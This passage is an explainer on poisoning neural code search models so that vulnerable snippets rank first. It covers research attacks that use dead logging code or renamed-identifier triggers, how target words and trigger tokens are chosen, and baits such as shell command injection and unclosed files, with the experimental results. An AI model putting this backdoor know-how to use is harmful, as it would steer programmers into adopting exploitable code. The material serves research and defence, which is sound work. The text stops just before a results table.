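# Poisoning neural code search to rank malicious snippets highly

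## How does neural code search work, and what can an attacker change?

Neural code search uses a neural network trained to score how similar code snippets are to a natural-language query, and ranks the snippets by that score. Programmers use it to find reusable functions, and some code-writing tools use it to fetch examples for a language model. The training data usually comes from public code, and the ranked snippets often do too, so strangers can contribute to both. Since 2022, researchers have shown in experiments on research models that altering training data or planting code can move vulnerable snippets up the rankings for chosen queries.

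In an example from *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a programmer searches for "return whether the given URI is valid" (a URI is a web address or similar identifier). The search model is a version of CodeBERT, a network pre-trained on code and its English descriptions. Its 13th result is a function from OAuthLib, a Python library for the OAuth authorisation protocol. The function checks addresses with a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) whose IPv6 section is incomplete. Sun and colleagues then altered part of the training data, trained the model on it, and added "sh" to a name inside the vulnerable function. The function then ranked first for the same query.

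The flaw is real and is listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database as *CVE-2022-36087*. According to the entry, it affects OAuthLib from version 3.1.1 until 3.2.1, which contains the patch. A malicious redirect address can cause a denial of service, both in applications that act as OAuth 2.0 providers and in those that call the library's `uri_validate` functions directly. The entry's severity rating lists a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. Developers who installed the library can upgrade, but those who copied the function from search results get no prompt to fix it, so the flaw stays in their programs until they notice it.

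### From comments to a ranked list

A search model needs many examples of a request paired with code that answers it, and hardly anyone has these in bulk. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, judged it economically infeasible to have experts write them, so they used the comment a programmer had already written above a function as the query and the function itself as the answer. Each comment with its function is a query–code pair.

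Most of the attack experiments use CodeSearchNet, a dataset that Husain and colleagues collected from public GitHub repositories. They included only repositories that were not copies ("forks") of others, were used by at least one other project, and had a licence that allowed redistribution, and they sorted the projects by stars and forks. They kept only the first paragraph of each comment, and removed comments of fewer than three tokens, functions of fewer than three lines, functions with "test" in the name, and near-duplicates. They counted 2,326,976 functions with documentation, in six programming languages, out of 6,452,446 functions in all.

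The attack papers put the Python share at 457,461 pairs. That number doesn't quite match the total, because Husain and colleagues list 503,502 documented Python functions. The smaller count matches the released files. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the dataset, *code search net*, lists 412,178 Python pairs for training, 23,107 for validation and 22,176 for testing, which add up to 457,461. The released files for all six languages hold 2,070,536 pairs. The discrepancy doesn't change the attack results, but percentages of "the dataset" in this literature generally mean percentages of the Python part.

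Comments are imperfect stand-ins for search queries. Programmers tend to write a function's comment at the same time as its code and in the same vocabulary, unlike a stranger typing a query, and some comments are out of date or not in English. Husain and colleagues saw the effect in their baselines. A self-attention model beat a much simpler bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, when comments served as the queries, but the bag-of-words model won on 99 realistic queries, most of them derived from Bing searches. Results measured on comments, as most of the attack results are, may therefore not carry over exactly to what people type.

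One encoder, a neural network, turns the query into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents it. A second encoder does the same for the code snippet. In the CodeSearchNet baselines, the code encoder first splits identifiers into their parts, so `camelCase` becomes `camel` and `case`. Each part gets its own vector, and the model pools these into a single vector of 128 numbers for the whole function. A short addition to a function's name is therefore a separate input to the model, though a human reader may overlook it.

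Both embeddings live in the same space, and the model compares them with a similarity function. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and c is the snippet's. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search tool computes this value for each candidate snippet, sorts the snippets from highest to lowest, and shows the top of the list.

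The snippets do not depend on the query, so an operator can compute all their embeddings offline and store them in an index. When a query arrives, only the query needs encoding. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that the embeddings can be computed offline in *You See What I Want You to See*, which introduced the first attack on such models, and *Survey of Code Search Based on Deep Learning* (2023) describes this as typical. Husain and colleagues searched their index with Annoy, a library that finds approximately the nearest vectors without comparing all of them. They indexed every function, including the roughly four million without comments.

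This shortcut works only if the model is a bi-encoder, which encodes query and code separately. A cross-encoder joins the query and the snippet into one sequence and produces a single score for the pair. *You Augment Me* (2024) explains that this is more accurate because the network's attention mechanism lets individual query words interact with individual code tokens, whereas a bi-encoder compares only two finished vectors. A cross-encoder is also slower, because, as *Revisiting Code Search in a Two-Stage Paradigm* (2022) notes, no snippet embedding can be computed beforehand. With a million snippets, it would have to run a million times per query. A common compromise is to have a bi-encoder pick tens or hundreds of candidates and a cross-encoder, acting as a reranker, rescore only those.

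Most of the models that the attacks were tried on are several years old, and encoders have changed a good deal since then. *CORE-Bench* (2026) lists CodeRankEmbed, a bi-encoder with 137 million parameters, alongside retrievers with 7 billion and the Jina code embeddings, which start from a language model for code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) also describes this shift towards embedding models made from large language models. The pipeline that the attacks exploit is still current. In *CLARC*, a benchmark for C and C++ code search, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call embedding-based retrieval the standard for searching large repositories, both in stand-alone search tools and in systems that feed retrieved code to a generator.

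### What training pulls together and pushes apart

At the start of training the embeddings mean nothing. They acquire meaning from a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Take a batch of N pairs, where dᵢ is the embedding of the i-th description and cᵢ that of its code. Husain and colleagues minimise

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cᵢ · dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ · dᵢ) ]

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the similarities between one description and all the snippets in the batch into shares that add up to 1. The loss is small when the matching snippet's share is close to 1. Each description is like a multiple-choice question in which the matching snippet is the right answer and the other snippets in the batch are the wrong ones.

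Suppose a description has similarity 2 with its own function and 1 and 0 with two others. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the right function gets 7.39/11.11, or 67%, and this description adds 0.41 to the sum in the loss. If training raises the first similarity to 3 and leaves the others alone, the right function's share rises to 84% and the description's contribution falls to 0.17. Lowering the similarity of the two wrong functions would also reduce the loss. Training does both, so it moves a description and its own code closer together in the space and moves the description away from everyone else's code. Other losses have much the same effect. Husain and colleagues tried cosine similarity and a max-margin objective and saw no significant change in results. *BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a later attack paper, states the objective as a softmax over one query's candidates,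 again with the matching snippet as the single correct answer.

The loss has no term for whether the code is correct or safe. Training rewards any feature that helps tell the matching function from the distractors, and names help a great deal. Wang and colleagues replaced the identifiers in C and C++ functions with neutral placeholders or random strings, without changing what the code does, and current models' retrieval scores dropped sharply. Further training on their data improved some models' general scores but didn't close the gap. This matters for poisoning because a pattern unrelated to what a function does can still move it far up or down the list.

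Relevance scores are a poor guide to quality for the same reason. *CoQuIR* (2025), a benchmark of 23 retrieval models that covers security among other qualities, reports that leading models often fail to rank sound implementations above flawed ones. Husain and colleagues had seen the problem earlier, when their human annotators complained that results from reasonably popular projects were functionally correct but had bad security practices. A clean model will therefore sometimes rank vulnerable code high without an attack, and OAuthLib's function, at rank 13, was already close to the first page. An attack has to be judged by how much higher it ranks such code than a clean model does.

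### Training pairs and the index

An outsider can try to change two parts of this system. Training-data poisoning alters the query–code pairs the model learns from. Index poisoning adds code to the collection the model searches, without changing the model itself.

To poison the training data, an attacker must get commented functions into whatever collection the model's developers use, and the developers must then train or retrain on it. The attacker does not need to know the model's architecture or training settings, and Sun and colleagues assume the attacker has no control over the training run. The difficulty is getting enough poisoned examples into the collection. Wan and colleagues used between 10,000 and 26,000, and the larger number was about 6% of the Python training set. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues poisoned about 5% to 12% of all training pairs, depending on the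 word they attacked.

Wan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get that much material into the training data by publishing it on GitHub and using fake accounts to make the repository look popular. This would not have been enough for CodeSearchNet, because Husain and colleagues also required that another project depend on the code. They removed near-duplicates too, which would have reduced thousands of copies of one function to one, so the attacker would need thousands of distinct functions. In the experiments, the researchers made the poisoned examples from CodeSearchNet's own functions, so the results show what a model learns from such data but not how much of it a real crawl would pick up. Wan and colleagues also exclude companies' private codebases, which an outside attacker cannot access.

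Index poisoning requires less of the attacker than poisoning the training data. One snippet may be enough, it needs no comment if the operator indexes undocumented functions, and it can take effect as soon as the operator adds it to the index, with no retraining. But because the attacker hasn't altered the model, the snippet's names and content must fit the expected queries well enough to score highly. An index also serves as the knowledge base for tools that generate code from retrieved examples, where a language model reads the planted code.

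The two routes are connected because a backdoor learned in training does nothing by itself. A backdoor is a hidden association that affects a model's output only when particular cues are present. In the URI case, the altered model favours functions that contain "sh", so the attack succeeds only if the index includes a vulnerable function with "sh" in one of its names. OAuthLib's own function lacks this addition, so the backdoor does not raise its rank. The attacker must therefore publish a modified copy and have the search tool index it. Sun and colleagues note that the training examples need comments, since the model has to connect a word with a pattern in code, but the vulnerable snippet does not need any.

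If the same crawl supplies both the training data and the search index, an attacker who gets code into that crawl can change both. This helps the attacker only up to a point, because thousands of harmless functions from the training set would then sit in the index with the same pattern as the vulnerable one. They would presumably rise for the same queries and compete with it.

### Target word, trigger and bait

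In a backdoor attack on code search, the target word is the ordinary word in a query that activates the backdoor. Attackers choose a common word, partly to reach more searches and partly because the training data must include enough descriptions that contain it. In CodeSearchNet's Python training set, Sun and colleagues find "return" in 11.9% of descriptions, "file" in 6.2% and "data" in 5.1%. Very common words such as "the" are unsuitable because search tools often filter them out. Some researchers, including Qi and colleagues, call the target word a "keyword".

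The trigger is a harmless-looking code pattern that makes the backdoored model rank a snippet high for queries containing the target word. Adding it must leave the code valid and its behaviour unchanged. Wan and colleagues used a few lines of logging code that never run, and Sun and colleagues added a short extension to a name in the code.

The bait is the vulnerable or malicious code that the attacker wants a programmer to adopt. Wan and colleagues' examples are code that opens a file and never closes it, and a call that passes a user's input to the operating system. The bait plays no part in the ranking and is separate from the trigger, which contains no vulnerability. A planted snippet contains both, and it should also do roughly what the programmer searched for, or the programmer will skip it. In the opening example, the target word is "URI", the trigger is "sh", and the bait is the incomplete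 regular expression.

### How the experiments measure success

An attack has to preserve the quality of ordinary search, because people would stop using a tool that had visibly got worse. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures that quality. It is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the correct snippet, so higher is better.

Average normalised rank (ANR) is the planted snippet's rank divided by the length of the ranked list, averaged over the queries that contain the target word. A lower ANR is better for the attacker. The attack success rate (ASR@k) is the share of those queries for which the planted snippet appears in the first k results.

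Suppose three queries contain the target word "file", and each search ranks 100 snippets.

| Query | Rank of the correct snippet | Rank of the planted snippet |
|---|---|---|
| read a file line by line | 1 | 3 |
| check whether a file exists | 2 | 8 |
| copy a file to a folder | 4 | 34 |

MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. ANR is (3% + 8% + 34%) / 3 = 15%. One of the three planted snippets is in the first five results and two are in the first ten, so ASR@5 is 33% and ASR@10 is 67%.

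Two attacks can have the same ANR but different ASR@k. If the planted snippets had ranked 14th, 15th and 16th, the ANR would still be 15%, but ASR@10 would be zero, and a programmer who reads only the first ten results would not see them. The length of the list also matters, because an ANR of 15% means an average rank of 15 among 100 snippets but 1,500 among 10,000.

The snippet's starting rank also matters. The URI function could rise only twelve places, whereas Wan and colleagues, and later Sun and colleagues, take a snippet from the middle of the list in their main experiments, add the trigger, and record its new rank. An attack with no effect would therefore have an ANR of about 50%. Clean models in Sun and colleagues' tests average 47.36%, because adding the trigger shifts the ranking a little even without a backdoor.

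## How do poisoned query–code pairs change what a search model ranks first?

Poisoned query–code pairs change a search model's rankings by repeatedly pairing a word with the same code. Suppose thousands of training descriptions contain the word "file", and the function paired with each one contains the same few lines of useless code. The model learns to associate those lines with "file" queries, so an attacker can add them to a vulnerable function to make it rank higher for those queries.

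Wan and colleagues presented their attack at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in November 2022. Their attacker can add material to the training data but has no access to the training run and doesn't type the queries. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MT4DP*, a paper on detecting such attacks, that programmers unknowingly activate the backdoor when they search with the target word.

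### The target words, the triggers and the baits

To choose their target words, Wan and colleagues split the descriptions in the Python data at the spaces and counted each word's occurrences. "This" came first with 9.93%, followed by "given", "list" and "file", and "data" was seventh. They targeted "file" and "data". They don't explain why they passed over the more common words, but "this" and "given" reveal little about what a programmer wants. Someone who searches with "file" probably wants code that opens, reads or deletes one, and an attacker can prepare a faulty version of that code.

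The trigger is dead code, which has no effect on what the function does. In its fixed form, it imports Python's logging module and starts a loop with `for i in range(0):`. The loop contains a call that would log a test message, but it never runs because the range is empty. Wan and colleagues put these same lines at the start of every poisoned function's body.

The second form varies the text using a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules with random choices. The grammar draws the loop's bound from the numbers between −100 and 0, picks one of five logging levels, and fills the message with five random letters, which allows about six billion variants. Two poisoned functions will rarely contain the same text, but all of them have the same structure of an import, an empty loop and a logging call.

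Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) designed both forms for neural models of code in general, in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*. They noted that a compiler pass that eliminates dead code could remove the trigger. Wan and colleagues argue that static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can't easily filter poisoned snippets out of a large collection without labelled examples. That seems too pessimistic for this trigger, because a loop over an empty range is easy to recognise once someone is looking for it. However, the one defence Wan and colleagues tested, a statistical check on the embeddings, missed most of the poisoned snippets.

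People can recognise the trigger too. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Neural Code Search Models*, asked developers to pick out the poisoned functions from a mixture. The developers reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the logging code, where 1 means catching every poisoned function and flagging no clean one. The researchers had told them that a quarter of the functions were poisoned and had shown them examples of backdoors in images or text, so a programmer skimming search results would be less alert. Still, the logging code is conspicuous enough that Sun and colleagues replaced it with a short addition to a name.

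Wan and colleagues tried two baits. The first is a function that opens a file and never closes it. Python collects written data in a buffer and may not send it to the disk until the program closes the file, so the omission can lose data as well as tie up resources. This is more a reliability bug than a security hole, but it is very hard to spot because the attacker adds nothing to the code. In one of their examples, the attacker only deletes a single line.

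The second bait, operating-system command injection, is more serious. The example is a short program that asks the user for a domain name, inserts the answer into a command, and has the operating system's shell run it. If the user types a domain name, a semicolon and a second command, the shell runs both commands. If the program takes input from strangers, they can run whatever commands they like on the machine.

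In the procedure that Wan and colleagues describe, only the planted snippet needs a bait. Each poisoned training pair matches a real description containing the target word with the harmless function it describes, and the trigger is added to that function. A vulnerability scanner run on the training set would therefore find nothing that the attacker had put there. Other passages in their paper, and the account by Chen, Liu and colleagues, describe trigger and bait appearing together in the training data, but the ranking effect doesn't depend on this.

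Wan and colleagues didn't test their proposed route into the training set, the GitHub repository that fake accounts make look popular.

### How the model learns the association

In an invented example, a training batch contains three pairs, one of which is poisoned. The poisoned pair's description is "count the lines in a file" and its function contains the trigger. Early in training, the model gives this description a similarity of 0.2 to its own function and of 0.6 and 0.4 to the other two. With the softmax loss that Husain and colleagues use, the exponentials of these similarities are 1.22, 1.82 and 1.49, which sum to about 4.54. The right function's softmax weight is 1.22/4.54 = 0.27, and the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

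Training uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each similarity. For this loss, the gradient is the softmax weight minus 1 for the right function and the softmax weight for each wrong function.

| Function | Similarity | Softmax weight | Gradient | Similarity after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, with the trigger | 0.2 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.93 |
| Second function | 0.6 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.20 |
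| Third function | 0.4 | 0.33 | +0.33 | 0.07 |

A negative gradient means that raising the similarity lowers the loss. Training moves each value against its gradient, and the last column shows a full step in that direction. This step would raise the right function's softmax weight to 0.53 and lower the loss to 0.64.

So far nothing distinguishes a poisoned pair from a clean one, because training treats every pair this way. The difference appears when we ask what changes inside the model. Training can't set a similarity directly. It adjusts the weights from which the model computes all its embeddings, so a change made for one pair carries over to others that contain the same words. The simplest kind of encoder, which adds up one vector for each word or code token, shows how this happens. The similarity between a description and a function is then

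s = Σ_w Σ_t (u_w · v_t)

where u_w is the vector of word w in the description and v_t is the vector of token t in the code. Every combination of a word and a token contributes one term, and in the example all of these terms get the same push of 0.73. The link between "count" and `logging` grows just as much as the link between "file" and `logging`.

The next poisoned pair might have the description "delete a temporary file". "Count" is gone, but "file" and `logging` appear together again, so training strengthens the link between them. Across thousands of poisoned pairs, the target word and the trigger are the only combination the attacker has ensured will recur every time. Common words such as "a" also often appear with the trigger, but they appear in other descriptions too, where the correct function has no trigger. Any triggered function in the batch is then a wrong answer, so training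 weakens the trigger's link to those words. Wan and colleagues used about 26,000 poisoned pairs and 40 passes over the data for two of their models, which would reinforce the link between "file" and the trigger roughly a million times.

Learning the link between "file" and the trigger also lowers the training loss. Wan and colleagues trained those two models in batches of 64 pairs, of which about four contain "file". A model that has learned only that "file" goes with the trigger can narrow the 64 candidates for a "file" description to four, which cuts its loss from log 64 = 4.16 to log 4 = 1.39. Few legitimate features of code would help a weak model that much. Real encoders combine words in more complicated ways than the sum above, but learning the link lowers their loss too.

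### How far the planted snippets rose

Wan and colleagues tested three models. They trained two from scratch: BiRNN, a recurrent network that reads a sequence in both directions, and a Transformer with three layers of self-attention. The third, CodeBERT, was already pre-trained on code and descriptions, and they trained it further for four passes over the poisoned data. Each planted snippet started in the middle of the ranking. The table gives results for the target word "file" and the fixed trigger, with every "file" pair in the training set poisoned. Arrows run from the clean model's result to the poisoned model's.

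| Model | ANR, "file" queries | ASR@5, "file" queries | ANR, other queries | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 50.37% → 4.43% | 0% → 72.96% | 47.85% → 82.68% | 0.1906 → 0.1640 |
| Transformer | 48.86% → 7.91% | 0% → 5.21% | 46.69% → 67.46% | 0.5783 → 0.5766 |
| CodeBERT | 43.81% → 29.07% | 0% → 0% | 45.36% → 53.00% | 0.9292 → 0.9177 |

The attack clearly succeeds on BiRNN, moving nearly three quarters of the planted snippets from the middle of the list into the first five results. Judging by the ANR, the rest ended up about 16% of the way down the list on average. But BiRNN is by far the worst search model of the three, with an MRR of 0.19 before poisoning.

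The Transformer's ANR looks almost as bad as BiRNN's, but only about one in 19 planted snippets reached the top five. The trigger moves a snippet above most of the irrelevant code, but usually not above the relevant code. On CodeBERT, the best search model, the snippets moved up by about 15 percentage points and none came near the top.

Poisoning did little harm to ordinary search. BiRNN's MRR fell the most, by 14%, which Wan and colleagues consider insignificant. They are probably right, because BiRNN's MRR was 0.1907 with the grammar trigger at the same poisoning rate. The difference between the two triggers looks like variation between training runs.

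Varying the trigger's text did little to weaken the attack on the models trained from scratch. With the grammar trigger, BiRNN's ANR for "file" was 4.5% and its ASR@5 was 77.7%, slightly better for the attacker than with the fixed trigger. The Transformer had an ANR of 8.2% and an ASR@5 of 2.9%. These models evidently learn the structure that the variants share and don't need an exact string. The attack was less effective on CodeBERT, which had an ANR of 38.0%.

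Chen, Sun and colleagues later repeated the attack with the fixed trigger and got nearly the same results for "file": an ANR of 4.52% and an ASR@5 of 73.09% on a recurrent model, and 7.40% and 5.11% on a Transformer. Wan and colleagues write that they added the poisoned pairs to the original dataset, which leaves unclear whether the unpoisoned versions of those pairs stayed in it. In the repeated experiment, the poisoned versions replaced the originals, since 25,761 poisoned and 386,417 untouched pairs make up the entire training set. Wan and colleagues probably did the same, because the results match so closely.

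The CodeBERT results are less stable. For the target word "data", Wan and colleagues report an ANR of 13.8% with the fixed trigger, while Chen, Sun and colleagues report 27.71%, about twice that. This makes it hard to say how resistant CodeBERT is, although neither group got more than 0.2% of the snippets into CodeBERT's first five results with the logging code. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a similar order of models when they reproduced three attacks with different kinds of trigger. The average ANR was 18.38% for BiRNN, 36.35% for CodeBERT and 31.73% for CodeT5, another pre-trained model.

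### Poisoning only some of the pairs

For their main results, Wan and colleagues assume that the attacker has poisoned every training pair that contains the target word. They also tried poisoning smaller shares of these pairs, again with the fixed trigger and the target word "file".

| Share of "file" pairs poisoned | Share of all training pairs | BiRNN ANR | BiRNN ASR@5 | Transformer ANR | Transformer ASR@5 | CodeBERT ANR |
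|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 0.3% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 45.3% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 10.3% | 3.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% | 39.3% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 11.1% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 44.2% |
| 100% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 73.0% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 29.1% |

BiRNN's ANR falls steadily as the share of poisoned pairs rises, and poisoning a quarter of the pairs moves the planted snippet from the middle of the list to the top 14%. ASR@5, however, stays low until three quarters of the pairs are poisoned, then jumps from 11.1% to 73.0%. It also jumps with the grammar trigger, from 9.1% to 77.7%, and rises from 17.2% to 55.3% with the fixed trigger when "data" is the target word.

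Wan and colleagues conclude only that more poison works better, but the training loss suggests why poisoning the last quarter of the "file" examples matters so much. At 75%, one "file" description in four is still paired with a correct answer that lacks the trigger. Ranking every triggered function above that answer would increase the loss, so the model has to rank some untriggered code highly. At 100%, no such pairs are left, so nothing in the training data discourages the model from putting triggered functions first for every "file" query. This is an inference from how the training works, and Wan and colleagues didn't test it. If it is right, their headline figure for BiRNN depends on poisoning every "file" example, which an outsider could hardly do because any real crawl would still include honest programmers' "file" functions.

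Results are erratic when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. With "data" as the target word and a quarter of its pairs poisoned, BiRNN's ANR was 45.0%, so the attack practically failed. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of poison, 1.3% of all training pairs. But 1.6% was enough to bring the ANR for "file" down to 14.0%, and with the grammar trigger, the ANR for "data" was 30.7% at the same 1.3%. Either there is a threshold near these percentages, or results vary a lot between single training runs.

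### Why the models differ

Wan and colleagues think CodeBERT resists the attack because pre-training on a large body of code makes it robust to small perturbations. The toy calculation suggests another possible reason, which is that training does little to teach a model the trigger if the model can already find the right function. If the model already gives that function a softmax weight of 0.95, the gradient on the function's similarity is −0.05, about a fifteenth the size of the gradient in the example.

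Results from Qi and colleagues cast doubt on both explanations. They used plain data poisoning as the baseline for their own attack, under different conditions. They inserted a very rare word into the poisoned queries, poisoned 10% of the samples, and trained all their models for ten passes. With the fixed trigger on Python code, BiRNN's ANR was 41.28%, so the planted snippet barely moved from the middle, while CodeBERT's was 7.63%. This reverses the order of the models that Wan and colleagues found. ASR@5 was low throughout, at 0.04% for BiRNN and 4.08% for CodeBERT. Their BiRNN was a much better search model than Wan and colleagues' version, with an MRR of 0.59, which may partly explain why the trigger had so little effect on it. But the trigger did affect their CodeBERT, which was an even better search model.

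Qi and colleagues argue that plain poisoning often fails because a description and its function usually share words. If both mention a "string" and a "number", for example, the model can match the pair through those words without using the trigger.

They also ran a test that supports this. Instead of poisoning random pairs, they matched each selected query with the least related function in the selection, then inserted the rare word and the trigger, so that almost nothing else could connect the two. With no other change to the attack, BiRNN's ASR@5 rose from 0.04% to 92.90%, and the Transformer's from 0.02% to 99.96%. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the attack depends on what else the model could learn from the poisoned pairs. The drawback for the attacker is that a careful dataset builder could check for comments that don't describe their functions.

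### Why triggered code sinks for other queries

In the main results, poisoning also affects queries without the word "file". A clean BiRNN ranks the triggered snippets for those queries near the middle of the list, at 47.85%. The poisoned one ranks them at 82.68%, about a third of the list lower. Wan and colleagues nevertheless take this figure as proof that the attack has no effect on other queries.

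The likely cause, again an inference, is how training uses wrong answers. When the attacker has poisoned all the "file" pairs, a triggered function appears only as a wrong answer for descriptions without "file", so training pushes the function and those descriptions apart. In a batch of 64 with four triggered functions, a model that has learned to rule them out for such a description has 60 candidates left, which lowers the loss only from 4.16 to 4.09. But about fifteen in sixteen descriptions lack "file", so training repeats this small push very often.

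The other measurements mostly fit this pattern. The logging lines alone don't explain the lower ranks, because the clean model doesn't rank snippets lower for containing them. On BiRNN, the ANR of triggered snippets for other queries rises from 59.0% to 67.2%, 78.0% and 82.7% as the poisoned share of "file" pairs goes from 25% to 100%. The Transformer's results at the same shares are less regular, at 52.4%, 56.0%, 54.8% and 67.5%. In the run where the attack on "data" failed, triggered snippets stayed at 48.0% for other queries, as if the model had learned neither to rank them higher for the target query nor to rank them lower for others.

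The planted snippet's drop in rank for searches it isn't meant for helps the attacker, because programmers who saw an irrelevant result with odd logging code in it might become suspicious.

### A snippet that rose from rank 9 to rank 1

Wan and colleagues illustrate the attack with a query from their test data: "Remove a file, and don't get annoyed if it doesn't exist". The clean Transformer ranks a suitable function first. The function calls Python's `os.remove` on the path and ignores the error if the file doesn't exist, but passes on any other error.

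The version with the bait ranks ninth. It has the same name and takes the same argument, but it inserts the path into an `rm -f` command and passes that command to the shell. The `-f` option makes the command ignore missing files, so the function does what the programmer asked for and would pass a quick test. But if the path comes from someone else, a file name that contains a semicolon and another command would make the shell run that command too.

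Wan and colleagues then added the fixed trigger to this version and ran the same query on the poisoned Transformer. With "file" in the query and the trigger in the function, the function moved to first place, ahead of the safe one. A programmer who reads the planted version closely could notice an import and a loop that never runs, but neither is dangerous. The dangerous line looks like a normal way of deleting a file.

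The second case uses the other trigger and the other bait. For the query "Simple file parsing generator", the planted function correctly splits a file into words but never closes the file. With a trigger from the grammar, a loop over `range(-35)`, this function also ranked first.

The researchers chose both cases from the attack's successes, on a model where about 5% of planted snippets rose from the middle of the list to the first five. Both also started well above the middle. The shell version ranked ninth because it is a real answer to the query, so it had only eight places to climb. Chen, Sun and colleagues measured the effect of a high starting rank by placing the fixed logging trigger in snippets that ranked 11th on CodeBERT, the model on which no snippet from the middle had reached the first five for "file". Of these, 64.90% reached the first ten and 20.75% reached the first five.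 The first figure makes the attack look stronger than it is, because a snippet had to rise only one place to count. Reaching the first five required a rise of at least six places.

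## How can a single renamed identifier act as the trigger?

A search model reads a name as a sequence of tokens, so training can associate one short token inside a name with a target word. Sun and colleagues used this in their 2023 attack, BADCODE. It adds an ending to one name in each poisoned function, whereas Wan and colleagues inserted several lines of dead code. In one example, BADCODE renames the variable `expired` to `expired_ite` in a function that deletes an expired file. The function works exactly as before, and programmers often add endings like this to names. The rest of the attack is the same as with dead code.

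### Choosing the token

Sun and colleagues removed stop words such as "the" from the comments in the training data and kept the 20 most frequent remaining words as possible target words. The top five were "return", "given", "list", "file" and "get". They also tried grouping the comments by topic and taking one leading word from each of 20 topics. Three quarters of these words were also on the first list, and the attack worked about as well.

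For each target word, the attacker collects every function whose comment contains it, splits the code into tokens, removes Python's keywords, and counts the remaining tokens. The model should easily connect the target word with a token that already appears often alongside it. But most of these frequent tokens are common everywhere. The ten most frequent tokens for "file" and the ten for "data" have four in common: `name`, `error`, `get` and `type`.

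A filter removes such tokens. For a token t and each of the other 19 target words w, it computes

share(t, w) = (occurrences of t in the functions for w) / (occurrences of all counted tokens in those functions)

and drops t if the share exceeds a threshold for any w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.1%, and that `get` makes up 1% of the tokens in "data" functions and `rb` makes up 0.02%. The filter then removes `get` from the candidates for "file" and keeps `rb`.

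The five highest-ranked tokens for "file" are `rb`, `xt`, `il`, `ite` and `wb`. Python programs use `rb` and `wb` as modes for opening a file to read or write raw bytes. The other three are fragments, because CodeBERT's tokenizer cuts names into pieces. For example, it splits `fromtimestamp` into `from`, `tim` and `estamp`. The attacker can use a piece even if it never appears as a complete name in the code.

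Chen and colleagues, who extended BADCODE in 2024 as HiBadCode, report that `rb` occurs 1,343 times in the "file" functions. The training set has about 25,800 of these functions, so at most one in 19 contains `rb` before the attack. If the attacker poisons every "file" pair, all of them contain it. The candidate with the next highest count, `temp`, is missing from the final list, presumably because it is also common with other target words.

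### Why random and shared tokens fail

To check the selection method, Sun and colleagues poisoned CodeBERT's training data with one token at a time and measured where snippets from the middle of the list ended up.

| Kind of token | Target word | ANR with each token | Average ANR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | file | `attack` 61.67%, `id` 46.87%, `eny` 35.40%, `zek` 35.55% | 44.87% |
| Frequent with both target words | file | `name` 43.27%, `error` 51.26%, `get` 51.93%, `type` 51.09% | 49.39% |
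| Frequent with both target words | data | `name` 39.88%, `error` 40.51%, `get` 47.04%, `type` 47.58% | 43.75% |
| Selected by BADCODE | file | `rb` 21.57%, `xt` 26.98%, `il` 15.22%, `ite` 21.32% | 21.27% |

The shared tokens fail because they carry little information about which function matches the description. In the earlier example of a batch of 64 pairs, a trigger that occurred only in the four "file" functions cut the loss on a "file" description from 4.16 to 1.39. If the trigger is `name` and a quarter of the other 60 functions also contain it, the model is left with 19 candidates and a loss of log 19 = 2.94. Learning the link between `name` and "file" therefore reduces the loss much less, and many clean examples contradict that link.

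This argument doesn't explain the random tokens. `zek` must be very rare in ordinary code, so it should be an excellent signal. Sun and colleagues say the model struggles to link random tokens to the target word because they have no existing association with it. That is plausible for a pre-trained model that sees the poisoned data only four times, since a token like `rb` starts with some association. But random tokens vary more than their average of 44.87% suggests. `eny` and `zek` lifted the snippets to about 35%, while snippets with `attack` ended up below the middle of the list.

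The researchers also point to self-attention values, which indicate how much weight the network gives a token when it processes the code. These values average 0.0133 for the selected tokens and 0.0046 for the random ones, but they match the rankings only loosely. With "data" as the target word, `error` had a value of 0.0152, as high as that of `ite`, yet its snippets stayed at 40.51% in the rankings.

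BADCODE ranks poisoned code higher than the dead-code attack does because it chooses the right token. On the same model and with the same target word, the dead-code attack's fixed logging code reached an ANR of 34.20%. The best random tokens did about as well, and the shared ones did worse, so moving the trigger from extra lines into a name doesn't by itself improve the ranking. The short name mainly makes the trigger harder to notice.

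### Choosing the name to change

The attacker also has to decide which name to extend. BADCODE picks the variable that appears least often in the function, because renaming it takes the fewest edits. It then chooses at random between this variable and the function's name, so that the trigger isn't always in the same place. In the OAuthLib example, it added the ending to the variable that holds the regular expression, renaming that variable `IPv6address_sh`.

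Renaming the identifier barely changes how a clean CodeBERT embeds a function. Sun and colleagues compared the embeddings of functions before and after adding the trigger, and the similarity stayed above 0.99. The logging code had a much more variable effect and moved some functions far from their original embeddings.

BADCODE comes in two versions. With a fixed trigger, every poisoned function gets the same token, such as `wb`. With a mixed trigger, each function gets one token drawn at random from the top five. The mixed version avoids putting one conspicuous ending into thousands of functions, but each token appears only about a fifth as often.

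### How far the planted snippets rose

The main experiments cover three target words and two pre-trained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. The researchers trained CodeBERT for four passes over the Python data and CodeT5 for one. Every pair containing the target word was poisoned, and the planted snippets again came from the middle of the list. The table gives the ANR.

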